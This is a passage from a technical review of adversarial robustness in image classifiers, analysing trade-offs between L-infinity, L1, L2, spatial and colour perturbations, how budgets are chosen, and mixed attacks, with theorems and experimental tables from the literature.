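At *p* = 1/2, *X*₀ carries no information, so every classifier has to rely on weak features, which the L-infinity attacker can reverse. No classifier can therefore resist L-infinity attacks better than chance, even if it doesn't have to handle rotations. The two accuracies can't add up to more than 1 at this setting, but that doesn't show that robustness to one attack excludes robustness to the other.

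At *p* = 95%, the inequality allows a classifier with 97% accuracy on rotated inputs to have 94.9% accuracy under L-infinity attack. The classifier that takes the sign of *X*₀ scores 95% on both, since rotations don't move *X*₀ and the L-infinity budget is too small to flip it. No classifier can exceed 95% under L-infinity attack here. A change of 4/√*d* can give the weak features the distribution they would have after any rotation, so *A*_rot is at least as large as *A*∞, and the inequality then limits *A*∞ to *p*. The sign classifier therefore matches the best L-infinity specialist and loses no accuracy to rotations, so in this model the gap to the specialists is zero.

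A robust classifier gives up the extra accuracy that the weak features could have provided on rotated inputs, and a similar amount on unrotated ones. The proof in the supplement to *Can we have it all?* applies the known argument about accuracy and L-infinity robustness to each rotation in turn, and the same inequality holds with ordinary accuracy in place of *A*_rot. The supplement also contains a version of the theorem that depends on the number of possible rotations. Kamath and colleagues interpret this version for *p* near 1/2 and nearly perfect L-infinity accuracy, a combination that the limit of *p* rules out.

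### Training on wider rotations

The experiments with trained networks give more direct evidence of a trade-off. Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers, without adversarial training, on randomly rotated images, increasing the maximum rotation from 0 to 180 degrees in either direction in steps of 30. Wider training ranges made the predictions more stable under rotation but less stable under L-infinity attack. For a 16-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on the full range, an attack of only 2/255 changed more than half of the predictions. On MNIST, accuracy under attack fell from about 65% without rotations in training to 20% with the full range, and the average L2 distance from a test image to the decision boundary fell from about 5 to below 4. Networks with quarter-turn symmetry built into their shared filters showed the same trend, as did networks trained on shifts.

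The reverse experiment trained networks with different L-infinity budgets and no extra rotations. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained with larger budgets changed their predictions more often when an image was rotated or shifted.

Kamath and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training. They tested the 16-layer CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity changes of 8/255 on upright images, and separately on images at random angles.

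| Training | L-infinity accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05% | 92.9% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary, with rotations up to 180° | 0.0% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| L-infinity | 44.9% | 80.1% | 33.1% |
| L-infinity, with rotations up to 180° | 32.8% | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| L-infinity first, then rotations | 0.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Rotations first, then L-infinity | 45.8% | 81.0% | 33.2% |
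| Rotations first, then both in gradual steps | 37.2% | 66.6% | 63.0% |

The two ordinary networks have almost no L-infinity accuracy at 8/255, so the decline with wider rotations is visible only at smaller budgets and is a loss of the little resistance that an ordinary network has. L-infinity training lowered accuracy on rotated images only from 34.0% to 33.1%, even though it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 points. This comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that L-infinity robustness reduces spatial robustness. The counts of changed predictions support that claim more strongly.

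The large drops in accuracy came from training for both at once. Adding the full range of rotations to L-infinity training lowered L-infinity accuracy by 12 points, but also accuracy on unaltered images by 25. The network handled upright and rotated images about equally well, but was worse at both. An 18-layer network of a more modern design lost less, about 10 points of L-infinity accuracy and 18 on unaltered images. A network that is too small or poorly trained for the combined task would show this pattern even without a conflict in the data.

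The order of training also mattered, because whichever kind came last erased the benefit of the other. The last row of the table comes from a curriculum that raised both the rotation range and the L-infinity budget whenever the learning rate dropped. With the same network design, it gained 4 points of L-infinity accuracy and 9 points on rotated images over training on the full range of both from the start, so that part of the lost accuracy was avoidable. The curriculum network still fell 7.7 points short of the L-infinity specialist's 44.9%.

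A longer attack of 100 steps reduced the accuracy of the L-infinity specialist to 43.3% and that of the network trained on both from the start to 32.7%, so weak attacks explain little of the difference between these two. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) later found a similar shortfall. Its best joint training method, which alternated between the perturbation types, fell short of the specialised models in every setting except the one where the attack combined both types on the same image.

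### Local deformations behave differently

Only some spatial perturbations conflict with L-infinity robustness. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, compared flow-based attacks, which move each pixel by its own small offset, with attacks that rotate and translate the whole image. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs, against L-infinity attacks with increasing numbers of steps. As the training attack grew stronger, accuracy under rotation and translation tended to fall, while accuracy under flow-based attack rose steadily.

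Sun and his co-authors attribute this to differences in which parts of the image each network relies on. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the output. Networks trained against pixel changes or flow-based attacks were most sensitive around the outlines of objects, while networks trained on rotations had sensitivity spread smoothly over many pixels. These maps are consistent with the explanation but don't test it. The accuracy results matter more here because they show that Theorem 2 of Tramèr and Boneh doesn't represent spatial attacks in general. The theorem models an attack that moves a cue away from its usual place, whereas a flow-based attack mostly disturbs pixels within small regions.

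### Colour changes and the slope of the loss

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) analyses how fast a network's loss rises around an image. Unlike the theorems above, its argument doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it holds only for very small perturbations.

A colour transformation has a few adjustable settings, such as hue or brightness. Changing one setting slightly moves all the pixel values in a particular direction. The directions for all the settings span a colour subspace *V*, which may differ from image to image. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and choose *q* so that L*q* is the dual of L*p*. Lemma 1 gives the expected worst-case loss for a small L*p* budget ε and a small colour budget κ:

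$$R_p=\mathbb E[L]+\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\|g\|_q+o(\varepsilon),\qquad R_c=\mathbb E[L]+\kappa\,\mathbb E\|g\|_{q;V}+o(\kappa).$$

The last norm is the fastest rise in loss per unit of change within the colour subspace *V*. A network needs a small gradient overall to resist L*p* changes, but only needs a gradient with little or no component in *V* to resist colour changes.

The gradient can't simply be zero, because Xie and colleagues assume that the network has to respond to some task-relevant direction *u*, with *g*·*u* at least equal to a required margin *C*. Lemma 2 then compares the smallest possible gradients:

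$$\min_g\|g\|_q=\frac{C}{\|u\|_p},\qquad \min_{g\perp V}\|g\|_q\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\operatorname{dist}_p(u,V)}.$$

The second minimum covers only gradients orthogonal to the colour subspace *V*, and its denominator is the distance from *u* to *V*. If *u* lies partly along *V*, this distance is smaller than the length of *u*, so a network insensitive to colour needs a steeper loss to keep the same margin.

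The reduction in L2 robustness from ignoring colour depends only on the angle φ between *u* and the colour subspace *V*. The distance from *u* to *V* is the length of *u* times sin φ, so ignoring colour multiplies the smallest gradient by 1/sin φ. At 90 degrees the gradient is unchanged. At 60 degrees it grows by 15%, and at 30 degrees it doubles, so an L2 change half as large produces the same rise in loss.

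Suppose colour is the horizontal direction, *C* = 1, and *u* = (0.87, 0.5), which has length 1 and lies 30 degrees from the horizontal. The smallest gradient that meets the margin is *u* itself. The smallest one with no horizontal part is (0, 2), which is twice as long. But a network can also reduce its sensitivity to colour without removing it. Halving the horizontal part gives (0.43, 1.25), which has length 1.32. The first half of the reduction therefore adds 32% of the original length, and the second half adds another 68%. Lemma 2 describes only full removal, which requires the longest gradient in this range.

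The size of the trade-off depends on the angle, which the lemma doesn't determine for real images. If the colour settings gave twelve independent directions among the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image, a random *u* would be almost perpendicular to all of them, and ignoring colour would typically lengthen the gradient by about 0.2%. The task direction for photographs isn't random, since colour helps to tell a ship from a truck, so its angle to the colour directions would have to be measured.

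If the colour budget κ is no larger than the L*p* budget ε, every colour change that the analysis allows is also an allowed L*p* change, so a network that resists the L*p* attacker also resists the colour attacker. A conflict requires colour changes larger than ε. Real colour attacks make large changes, but an approximation for very small perturbations describes them less well.

The margin assumption is harder to justify. Xie and colleagues impose it on the gradient of the loss, but this gradient is close to zero for a network that correctly classifies an image and everything near it with high confidence. Either perturbation then raises the loss very little to first order, so the network doesn't have to trade one kind of robustness for the other. The assumption therefore excludes the classifiers that would show that the trade-off is avoidable.

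Xie and colleagues use the analysis to motivate a defence that sends different kinds of attack through separate parts of the network. But the lemmas apply to the input gradient of any differentiable model, including one with separate parts, so they don't explain why the separation should help. The result is also stated only for 1 < *p* < ∞, while the experiments include L-infinity pixel attacks. This gap matters less because the central inequality still holds at *p* = ∞.

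### How strong the proofs are

Most of these results can be compared by their gap to the specialists, using the best possible classifiers instead of trained ones. In Tramèr and Boneh's numerical case, the specialists reach at least 92%, while a joint classifier's average accuracy, and therefore its union accuracy, is at most about 57.5%, so the gap is at least 34 points.

| Perturbation types | Setting | Classifiers covered | Smallest possible cost of joint robustness |
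|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, rotation and translation (Tramèr and Boneh) | One artificial distribution | All | At least 34 points of union accuracy at *N* = 49 |
| L-infinity, random rotation (Kamath and colleagues) | One artificial distribution | All | None |
| L*p*, colour (Xie and colleagues) | Any data, if the margin assumption holds | Only those that ignore colour exactly | No figure in accuracy; for L2, a loss gradient 1/sin φ times as large |
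| L2, L-infinity (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell) | Two concentric spheres | All | None in worst-case distance |

The last row refers to the spheres from the previous section, where one boundary has the best worst-case distance in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh say the advantages of their own model over the spheres are that it covers spatial attacks and treats the two classes symmetrically.

Only Theorem 2 comes close to showing that robustness to one perturbation type rules out robustness to another. It covers every classifier, but it depends on a strong feature that becomes hard to distinguish from its neighbours. The colour analysis needs no such feature, but it limits only the local slope of the loss. A steeper loss doesn't necessarily make a network less accurate under attack, because an attack succeeds only if it raises the loss enough to change the predicted label.

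## How norm balls overlap and how their sizes are chosen

Whether two perturbation types conflict depends on their budgets as well as their shapes. In Tramèr and Boneh's first theorem, reducing the L1 budget from 2 to 1.95 was enough to stop the two types from being mutually exclusive. Photographs have no natural budgets, so researchers have to choose the budgets themselves, and their choice determines how much the perturbation sets overlap.

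### When one ball contains another

A norm ball is the set of all changes whose norm is at most the budget. If one ball lies entirely inside another, a model that resists every change in the larger ball also resists every change in the smaller one, so there is no trade-off between them.

For L1 and L-infinity, two extreme changes determine whether this happens. An L1 attacker can put the whole budget ε₁ on one number, and this change fits inside the L-infinity ball only if ε₁ is at most ε∞. An L-infinity attacker can move all *d* numbers by ε∞. That change has an L1 norm of *d*ε∞, so it fits inside the L1 ball only if *d*ε∞ is at most ε₁. Neither ball contains the other when

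$$\varepsilon_\infty<\varepsilon_1<d\,\varepsilon_\infty .$$

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the condition for any two norms with *p* < *q*:

$$\varepsilon_q<\varepsilon_p<d^{\,1/p-1/q}\,\varepsilon_q .$$

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets, with *d* = 3,072, meet the condition for all three pairs of norms.

| Budget in question | Compared with | Neither ball contains the other between | Usual value |
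|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L-infinity at 8/255 | 0.031 and 96.4 | 12 |
| L2 | L-infinity at 8/255 | 0.031 and 1.74 | 0.5 |
| L1 | L2 at 0.5 | 0.5 and 27.7 | 12 |

The L2 budget can grow less than the L1 budget before its ball contains the whole L∞ ball of radius 8/255, which happens at an L2 radius of 1.74. These limits leave out the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which removes part of each ball and matters most for L1 attacks.

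### The union and the convex hull

Suppose a classifier resists every change in the L1 ball and every change in the L-infinity ball. It then also resists some L2 changes, because small enough L2 changes lie in one of the two balls. Croce and Hein calculated the smallest L2 norm of a change that lies outside both:

$$\min_{r\notin B_1\cup B_\infty}\|r\|_2=\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2+\frac{(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}} .$$

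For the usual budgets this is

$$\sqrt{0.0314^2+\frac{(12-0.0314)^2}{3071}}\approx0.22 .$$

The change at this distance moves one number by 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by about 0.0039, roughly one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Any slightly larger version exceeds both budgets, so neither guarantee covers it.

A linear classifier has a stronger guarantee, which extends to the convex hull of the two balls. The hull contains every weighted average of a change from one ball and a change from the other. Its nearest outside point has the L2 norm

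$$\min_{r\notin C}\|r\|_2=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}},$$

where *C* is the hull and α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5 and α is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.61. A good approximation is √(ε₁ε∞). The nearest change outside the hull moves about 382 numbers by roughly 8/255 each, which uses up both budgets at once. Unlike the radius for the union, this one doesn't shrink as the number of pixels grows.

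On CIFAR-10, with an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the largest L2 ball inside the union of the two balls has radius 0.22, and the largest inside their convex hull has radius 0.61. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 falls between these values. A linear classifier that is robust to both the L1 and L-infinity balls is also robust to their convex hull, and therefore to the L2 ball, but this doesn't hold for classifiers in general.

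Mixing two changes to an input changes a linear classifier's margin by the weighted average of their separate effects. If the margin is 1, and one change lowers it by 0.9 and another by 0.7, then half of each lowers it by 0.8. So if neither change flips the answer alone, a weighted average of them can't either.

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. These networks divide the space of possible images into many regions and apply a different linear classifier in each. The argument holds only if the region around an image contains both balls. Otherwise, a mixed change may cross into a region with different weights, where it can do more damage than either of its parts.

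Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, therefore treat the hull radius as a rule of thumb for neural networks, and use it to justify training on L1 and L-infinity attacks alone. They tested this rule by training an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network for three more epochs with different pairs of budgets, ranging from 16/255 for L-infinity and 6 for L1 to 4/255 for L-infinity and 24 for L1. The hull radius stayed at about 0.62, while the union radius more than tripled, from about 0.13 to 0.44. The networks had similar L2 robustness at every attack size, as expected from their similar hull radii.

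But all of these networks started from the same L-infinity specialist, which already kept 59.8% accuracy against L2 changes of 0.5. An L1 specialist trained from scratch kept 64.9% against the same changes, although an L1 ball of radius 12 contains all L2 changes only up to 0.22. Taking the convex hull doesn't raise that limit, because the ball is already convex. Trained networks can resist L2 changes well beyond what the geometry guarantees, so the similar curves may have another cause.

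### How much volume the balls share

*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) proves that when an L2 ball and an L-infinity ball have equal volume, the share of volume they have in common falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Two-dimensional drawings, in which the balls mostly coincide, are therefore misleading for images, which have many more dimensions.

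The L-infinity ball of radius 1 is a cube. The squared coordinates of a random point in this cube average 1/3, so when the number of dimensions *d* is large, the point's squared length is almost always close to *d*/3. The L2 ball with the same volume has a squared radius of about 0.234*d*, so a random point of the cube almost never falls inside it. For CIFAR-10, the bound in the proof puts the shared volume at about one part in 10¹³. The paper's table lists 10⁻⁵⁷⁸, which doesn't follow from that bound.

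Araujo and his co-authors take this as the reason training against one norm protects poorly against the other. The result depends heavily on giving the two balls equal volume, which on CIFAR-10 means budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity and 0.8 for L2. At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, about a fifth of the L2 ball lies inside the L-infinity ball.

Comparing volumes also exaggerates how far apart the balls are. A typical point in the L2 ball of radius 0.8 exceeds the L-infinity limit of 0.03 in only about 4% of its 3,072 coordinates. Reducing those coordinates to a magnitude of 0.03 brings the point inside the L-infinity ball and moves it by only about a tenth of the original perturbation's L2 length.

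Shared volume doesn't predict how well robustness transfers. More than a third of the L1 ball of radius 12 lies inside the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, a larger share than of the L2 ball. Yet Croce and Hein's L-infinity specialist, an 18-layer network trained from scratch, kept 59.7% accuracy under L2 attack and only 6.3% under L1 attack. In Araujo and colleagues' own experiments, L-infinity training raised accuracy under L2 attack from 0% to 37%, compared with 52% for L2 training, although the volume argument suggests that it should fail almost completely.

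An L1 attack concentrates its budget on the few pixels that matter most, whereas a random L1 change spreads it thinly over all of them. When Croce and Hein attacked ordinary networks with both L1 and L-infinity attacks, none of the adversarial examples found under one norm lay inside the other norm's ball.

Araujo and his team measured how L2 attacks change when a network is trained against L-infinity attacks. On an undefended network, the largest change an L2 attack made to any single input value averaged 0.075. After L-infinity training, it averaged 0.200, while the attack's L2 length stayed at 0.83. The attack now made larger changes in fewer places, where L-infinity training gives no protection.

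### Ways to make budgets comparable

An L1 norm of 12 and an L-infinity norm of 8/255 have no common unit, so researchers need some other principle to judge whether they are equally severe. Most choose budgets by convention. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, still use the usual three budgets as their reference for CIFAR-10. Shared budgets allow comparisons across papers but don't establish that the different attacks are equally severe.

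Budgets are less standardized for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each photograph is usually processed as 150,528 numbers. Scionis and colleagues use an L1 budget of 40, less than a sixth of the 255 that Croce and Hein use.

 The last two columns of this table apply the formulas for the union and the hull to each set of budgets.

| Dataset and source | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Largest L2 ball in the union | Largest L2 ball in the hull |
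|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, usual budgets | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| ImageNet, Croce and Hein | 4/255 | 2 | 255 | 0.66 | 2.00 |
| ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues | 4/255 | 3 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Croce and Hein chose an L2 budget of 2 because robust accuracy was still around 40% at that budget. It also matches the hull radius for their L1 and L-infinity budgets almost exactly. With the budgets in the last row, the L2 ball extends far beyond the hull, so even a linear classifier that resists the L1 and L-infinity attacks may fail against L2 attacks.

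Perturbation sizes can also be chosen to make different attacks equally hard to resist. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured an attack's strength by how well a model trained only against that attack can resist it. They used 100 ImageNet classes and eight attacks, including simulated fog and snow. For each attack, they trained models at a range of perturbation sizes and recorded the best accuracy that any of them reached at each test size.

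The smallest test size for an attack is the largest one that a specialist can withstand almost without loss, within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network scores on clean images. The largest is the point where the specialists' accuracy falls below 25% or the altered images begin to confuse people. Between these limits, Kang and his co-authors picked the six sizes at which specialists did about as well as L-infinity specialists do against L-infinity attacks. A network's score against an attack is then

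$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{sum of the network's accuracies at the six sizes}}{\text{sum of the best specialist accuracies at the same sizes}} .$$

Choosing budgets that make the attacks equally difficult works well for measuring the gap to the specialists, because no single attack is so much harder than the rest that it alone sets the benchmark. But the calibration depends on how good the specialists are. Croce and Hein raised the best known accuracy against L1 changes of 12 on CIFAR-10 from 60.3% to 70.2%, using a larger network and extra data. To keep the attacks equally difficult, the L1 budget would then have to grow, even though the images and how people see them had not changed.

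A third option is to set budgets so that changes look equally large to people, but Lp norms measure perceived size poorly. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an L2 change of 19 replaces the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while a random change of the same length is imperceptible.

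Some researchers instead use LPIPS, a distance that compares a trained network's internal responses to two images. *Position* (2024) describes such measures as approximations of the true space of attacks. It also notes that most of this research covers only imperceptible changes, while real attackers may use visible ones.

No such measure is likely to be perfect. Tramèr and his co-authors call a distance aligned with human labels if it places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a classifier could give each new image the label of its nearest labelled example.

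### How budgets change the measured result

*S2O* reports the same training methods for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network at two sets of budgets. The L1 budget is 12 in both.

| Training method | L-infinity 2/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 | Union | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 1.5 | L1 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | 73.3% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 41.0% | 25.5% | 52.9% | 25.5% |
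| Tramèr and Boneh | 72.1% | 63.6% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| Jiang and Singh | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| Jiang and Singh, with *S2O* | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

L1 attacks alone determine the union accuracy at the smaller budgets. At the larger budgets, L2 attacks determine it almost entirely, and L1 attacks become the easiest of the three types to withstand.

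The containment conditions explain part of this. A change of 2/255 to all 3,072 numbers has an L2 norm of only 0.43, so the L-infinity ball of that radius lies entirely inside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. At these budgets, L-infinity attacks can't lower the true union accuracy, which depends only on the L1 and L2 attacks. At the larger budgets, the L2 radius of 1.5 is close to the 1.74 at which the L2 ball would contain the whole L-infinity ball. The L2 ball of radius 1.5 contains every L1 change that spreads its budget evenly over 64 or more numbers.

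Croce and Hein's method also falls further behind Tramèr and Boneh's, from 1 point at the smaller budgets to 10 points at the larger ones. It trains only on L1 and L-infinity attacks, and the hull that should protect against L2 attacks reaches an L2 radius of 0.61, well short of 1.5. Because the method never trained for L2 changes of that size, its results at the larger budgets don't show that L2 robustness conflicts with the other two.

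The limiting perturbation type also differs between datasets. Croce and Hein found L-infinity the hardest of the three on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets, but L1 the hardest on ImageNet at their budget of 255.

The perturbation budget used in training also matters. Kang and colleagues trained L-infinity specialists with budgets from 1 to 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and tested each against L-infinity and L2 attacks.

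| L-infinity training budget | Accuracy on clean images | L-infinity score | L2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 |

L-infinity training improved both L-infinity and L2 robustness up to a budget of 4. From 4 to 16, the L-infinity score kept rising while the L2 score fell. Whether the two kinds of robustness appear to support each other or trade off therefore depends on the range of budgets tested. Accuracy on clean images fell by 13 points between budgets of 4 and 32, which explains only part of the 32-point drop in the L2 score.

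This loss is avoidable on the same images and at the same attack sizes. A network trained on L2 attacks at the largest budget scored 80.4 against L-infinity attacks and 87.7 against L2 attacks.

The attack size used in testing can change the conclusion even for a fixed network. One of Kang's L2-trained networks seemed to resist small elastic deformations well, but tests with larger ones showed that its robustness had hardly transferred. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 CIFAR-10 networks at different L2 budgets, and 17 moved at least five places in the ranking. A joint model and an L-infinity specialist swapped places at a budget above the usual 0.5.

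Scionis and his co-authors therefore recommend measuring accuracy over the whole range of budgets and ranking networks by the area under the resulting curve. This removes the need to choose a single budget for each norm. It doesn't settle which L1 budget to pair with which L-infinity budget, and calculating union accuracy requires that choice.

### When a change alters the true label

Budgets also have an upper limit, because a large enough change turns an image into a picture of something else. The absolute limit for L-infinity is 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, but the correct label usually changes well before that.

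Tramèr and colleagues define the limit for an image *x* with label *y* as the smallest change that makes people assign it to another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|r\|:\ \mathcal O(x+r)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

Here 𝒪 stands for the label people would give, and ⊥ for images they can't label. A classifier that keeps its answer for every change up to some budget above ε*(*x*) must be wrong about at least one altered image. The usual definition of robust accuracy counts this mistake as a success, because it compares the classifier's answer with the original label.

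To find such images on MNIST, the researchers took a test digit and searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the test digit towards that match within the budget. They made 100 examples this way for each setting, and one researcher also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty evaluators labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An example counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new label.

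| Allowed change | Automated examples with a new label | Handmade examples with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | Not reported |
| L-infinity 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The successful examples in the first row changed only about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

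The team then tested a network with a proven guarantee of at least 87% accuracy on the test set under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples with that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but it covers changes that turn one digit into another.

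On the automated examples that had changed people's labels at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while Binary-ABS, a defence designed to resist L-infinity changes, agreed only 8% of the time. These percentages come from just 37 images, but the pattern was the same at 0.3. In a separate series of networks trained with increasing L-infinity budgets, agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended one did, so small budgets reduce this problem but don't remove it.

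Standard test sets don't reveal the error because they contain few images close to the boundary between two classes. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude features can predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after L-infinity changes of 0.4, but it is a poor guide to whether a person would read a shape as an 8.

The evidence is thinner for photographs. Tramèr and his co-authors cite work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and other work in which changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. The usual budget of 8/255 is well below both, but it may still be too large for some images. In the small human test by Bartoldson and colleagues, about one in ten attacked images no longer looked like its official label. Human tests at the usual L1 and L2 budgets would show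 whether those budgets are safer.

The same limit can produce an apparent trade-off between perturbation types. Tramèr and his team trained MNIST networks against an attacker who slightly rotates and shifts a digit and then adds L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. Robust accuracy fell as the L-infinity budget grew. A small shift can bring a digit closer to one from another class, and the L-infinity change can then turn it into that digit, so a fully robust network would have had to give wrong answers. The networks trained with rotations and shifts also agreed with people more often on the altered digits than those trained on L-infinity changes alone, and part of the robust accuracy they lost had come from answers that people would call mistakes.

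## Attacks that mix two perturbation types

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who uses only one perturbation type on each image. A real attacker could both rotate a photograph slightly and add noise to it. A network that resists each change separately may fail when they are combined, so the size of the trade-off also depends on whether the attacker can combine perturbation types.

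### Splitting the budgets

Tramèr and Boneh introduced the affine attack, which spends a fraction β of one budget and the remaining 1 − β of the other on the same input:

$$S_{\text{affine}}(S_1,S_2)=\{\,r_1+r_2:\ r_1\in\beta S_1,\ r_2\in(1-\beta)S_2,\ 0\le\beta\le1\,\}.$$

Here β*S*₁ is the first perturbation set with its budget multiplied by β. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity and 12 for L1, an even split allows a change of up to 4/255 to every pixel value, plus further changes whose sizes total at most 6. The attacker may choose a different β for each image. Setting β to 0 or 1 uses only one perturbation type, so an affine attacker can do anything an attacker limited to one type per image can. For two norm balls, the affine set is their convex hull.

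According to Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3, mixing two L*p* attacks gains nothing against a linear classifier, whatever the data. The reason is the averaging that also extends a linear classifier's guarantee to the convex hull. If *u* lies in one ball and *v* in the other, the mixed change alters the classifier's total by

$$w^\top\big(\beta u+(1-\beta)v\big)=\beta\,w^\top u+(1-\beta)\,w^\top v .$$

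This can't be more harmful than the worse of *u* and *v* alone, so the error under affine attack equals the union error.

The claim depends on the attacker using only part of each budget. If the attacker could use both budgets in full, the two effects would add up instead of averaging out, and mixing would help even against a linear classifier.

### Budgets at which only mixing forces chance

A non-linear classifier can resist both pure attacks and still fail against a mixed one. Tramèr and Boneh prove this in Theorem 11 for the distribution with one strong feature *x*₀ and many weak ones, with α = 2 and *p*₀ = 97.7%. With budgets of 1.5η for L-infinity and 3 for L1, a union error of 35% is possible, but every classifier has an error of at least 50% under affine attack.

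The mixed attack erases the evidence instead of reversing it. Two thirds of the L-infinity budget is η, which is enough to shift the mean of every weak feature to zero. One third of the L1 budget is 1, which is enough to set *x*₀ to zero. Inputs with either label then have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guess. Erasing a feature takes half the change that reversing it takes, so a mixed attack can reduce every classifier to chance whenever

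$$\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon_\infty}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon_1}\le1 .$$

The classifier that withstands the pure attacks is

$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(3\operatorname{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d x_i\Big).$$

The classifier can't be linear, because by Claim 3 a linear classifier with a union error below 50% would also have an affine error below 50%. Its only non-linear part is the sign of *x*₀, which limits the damage from an L1 attack. If the classifier used 3*x*₀ instead, an L1 attacker could put the whole budget of 3 on *x*₀ and lower the total by 9. With the sign, moving *x*₀ past zero lowers the total by 6, and moving it further has no effect. The attacker can only use the rest of the budget on the weak features, where it has almost no effect.

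The average margins below are for inputs whose *x*₀ matches the label, with *d* = 10,000. Random variation in the weak features gives each margin a standard deviation of 2.

| Attack | Classifier using 3*x*₀ | Classifier using 3 sign(*x*₀) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| L-infinity, budget 1.5η | 0.91 | 1 |
| L1, budget 3 | −2 | 0.96 |
| Mixed, two thirds L-infinity and one third L1 | −0.06 | −3 |

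By Claim 3, the linear classifier's margin under the mixed attack is the weighted average of its margins under the pure attacks. The other classifier keeps a positive average margin against both pure attacks, which gives it a union accuracy of about 67%. But a third of the L1 budget is enough to bring *x*₀ to zero, and the L-infinity part of the attack pushes it slightly past. The mixed attack therefore achieves the full effect of the L1 attack using only a third of the L1 budget, and accuracy falls to about 7%.

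The published proof mistakenly assumes that reversing the sign of *x*₀ takes an L1 perturbation of size 2, when any size over 1 is enough. With 200 weak features, the fewest the theorem allows, this classifier's actual union error is about 37.5%. Lowering the weight on the sign from 3 to 3 − 2/√*d* brings the error back to 35%, so the theorem still holds.

Mixing also removes the exception to the original exclusion result at an L1 budget of 1.95, where a classifier could rely on *x*₀ only when it was very close to +1 or −1. An attacker who mixes can use 3% of the L1 budget to move *x*₀ out of those ranges and 97% of the L-infinity budget on the weak features, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to about 3%. No other classifier can do much better than chance, because an almost even split sets *x*₀ to zero and leaves the weak features with about half a percent of their usual average, which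 limits accuracy to about 50.4%. Whether two perturbation types exclude each other therefore depends on both the budgets and whether the attacker may mix.

### Noise on top of a rotation

Claim 3 doesn't extend to spatial perturbations. In Tramèr and Boneh's model of rotations and translations, an attacker with a fraction β of the budget can move *x*₀ to β*N* positions instead of *N*. Halving a norm-ball budget halves the damage an attacker can do to a linear classifier, but a small part of a spatial budget may be enough to do the full damage, because the most harmful swap may be with a nearby position. The attacker can then use nearly the whole noise budget as well.

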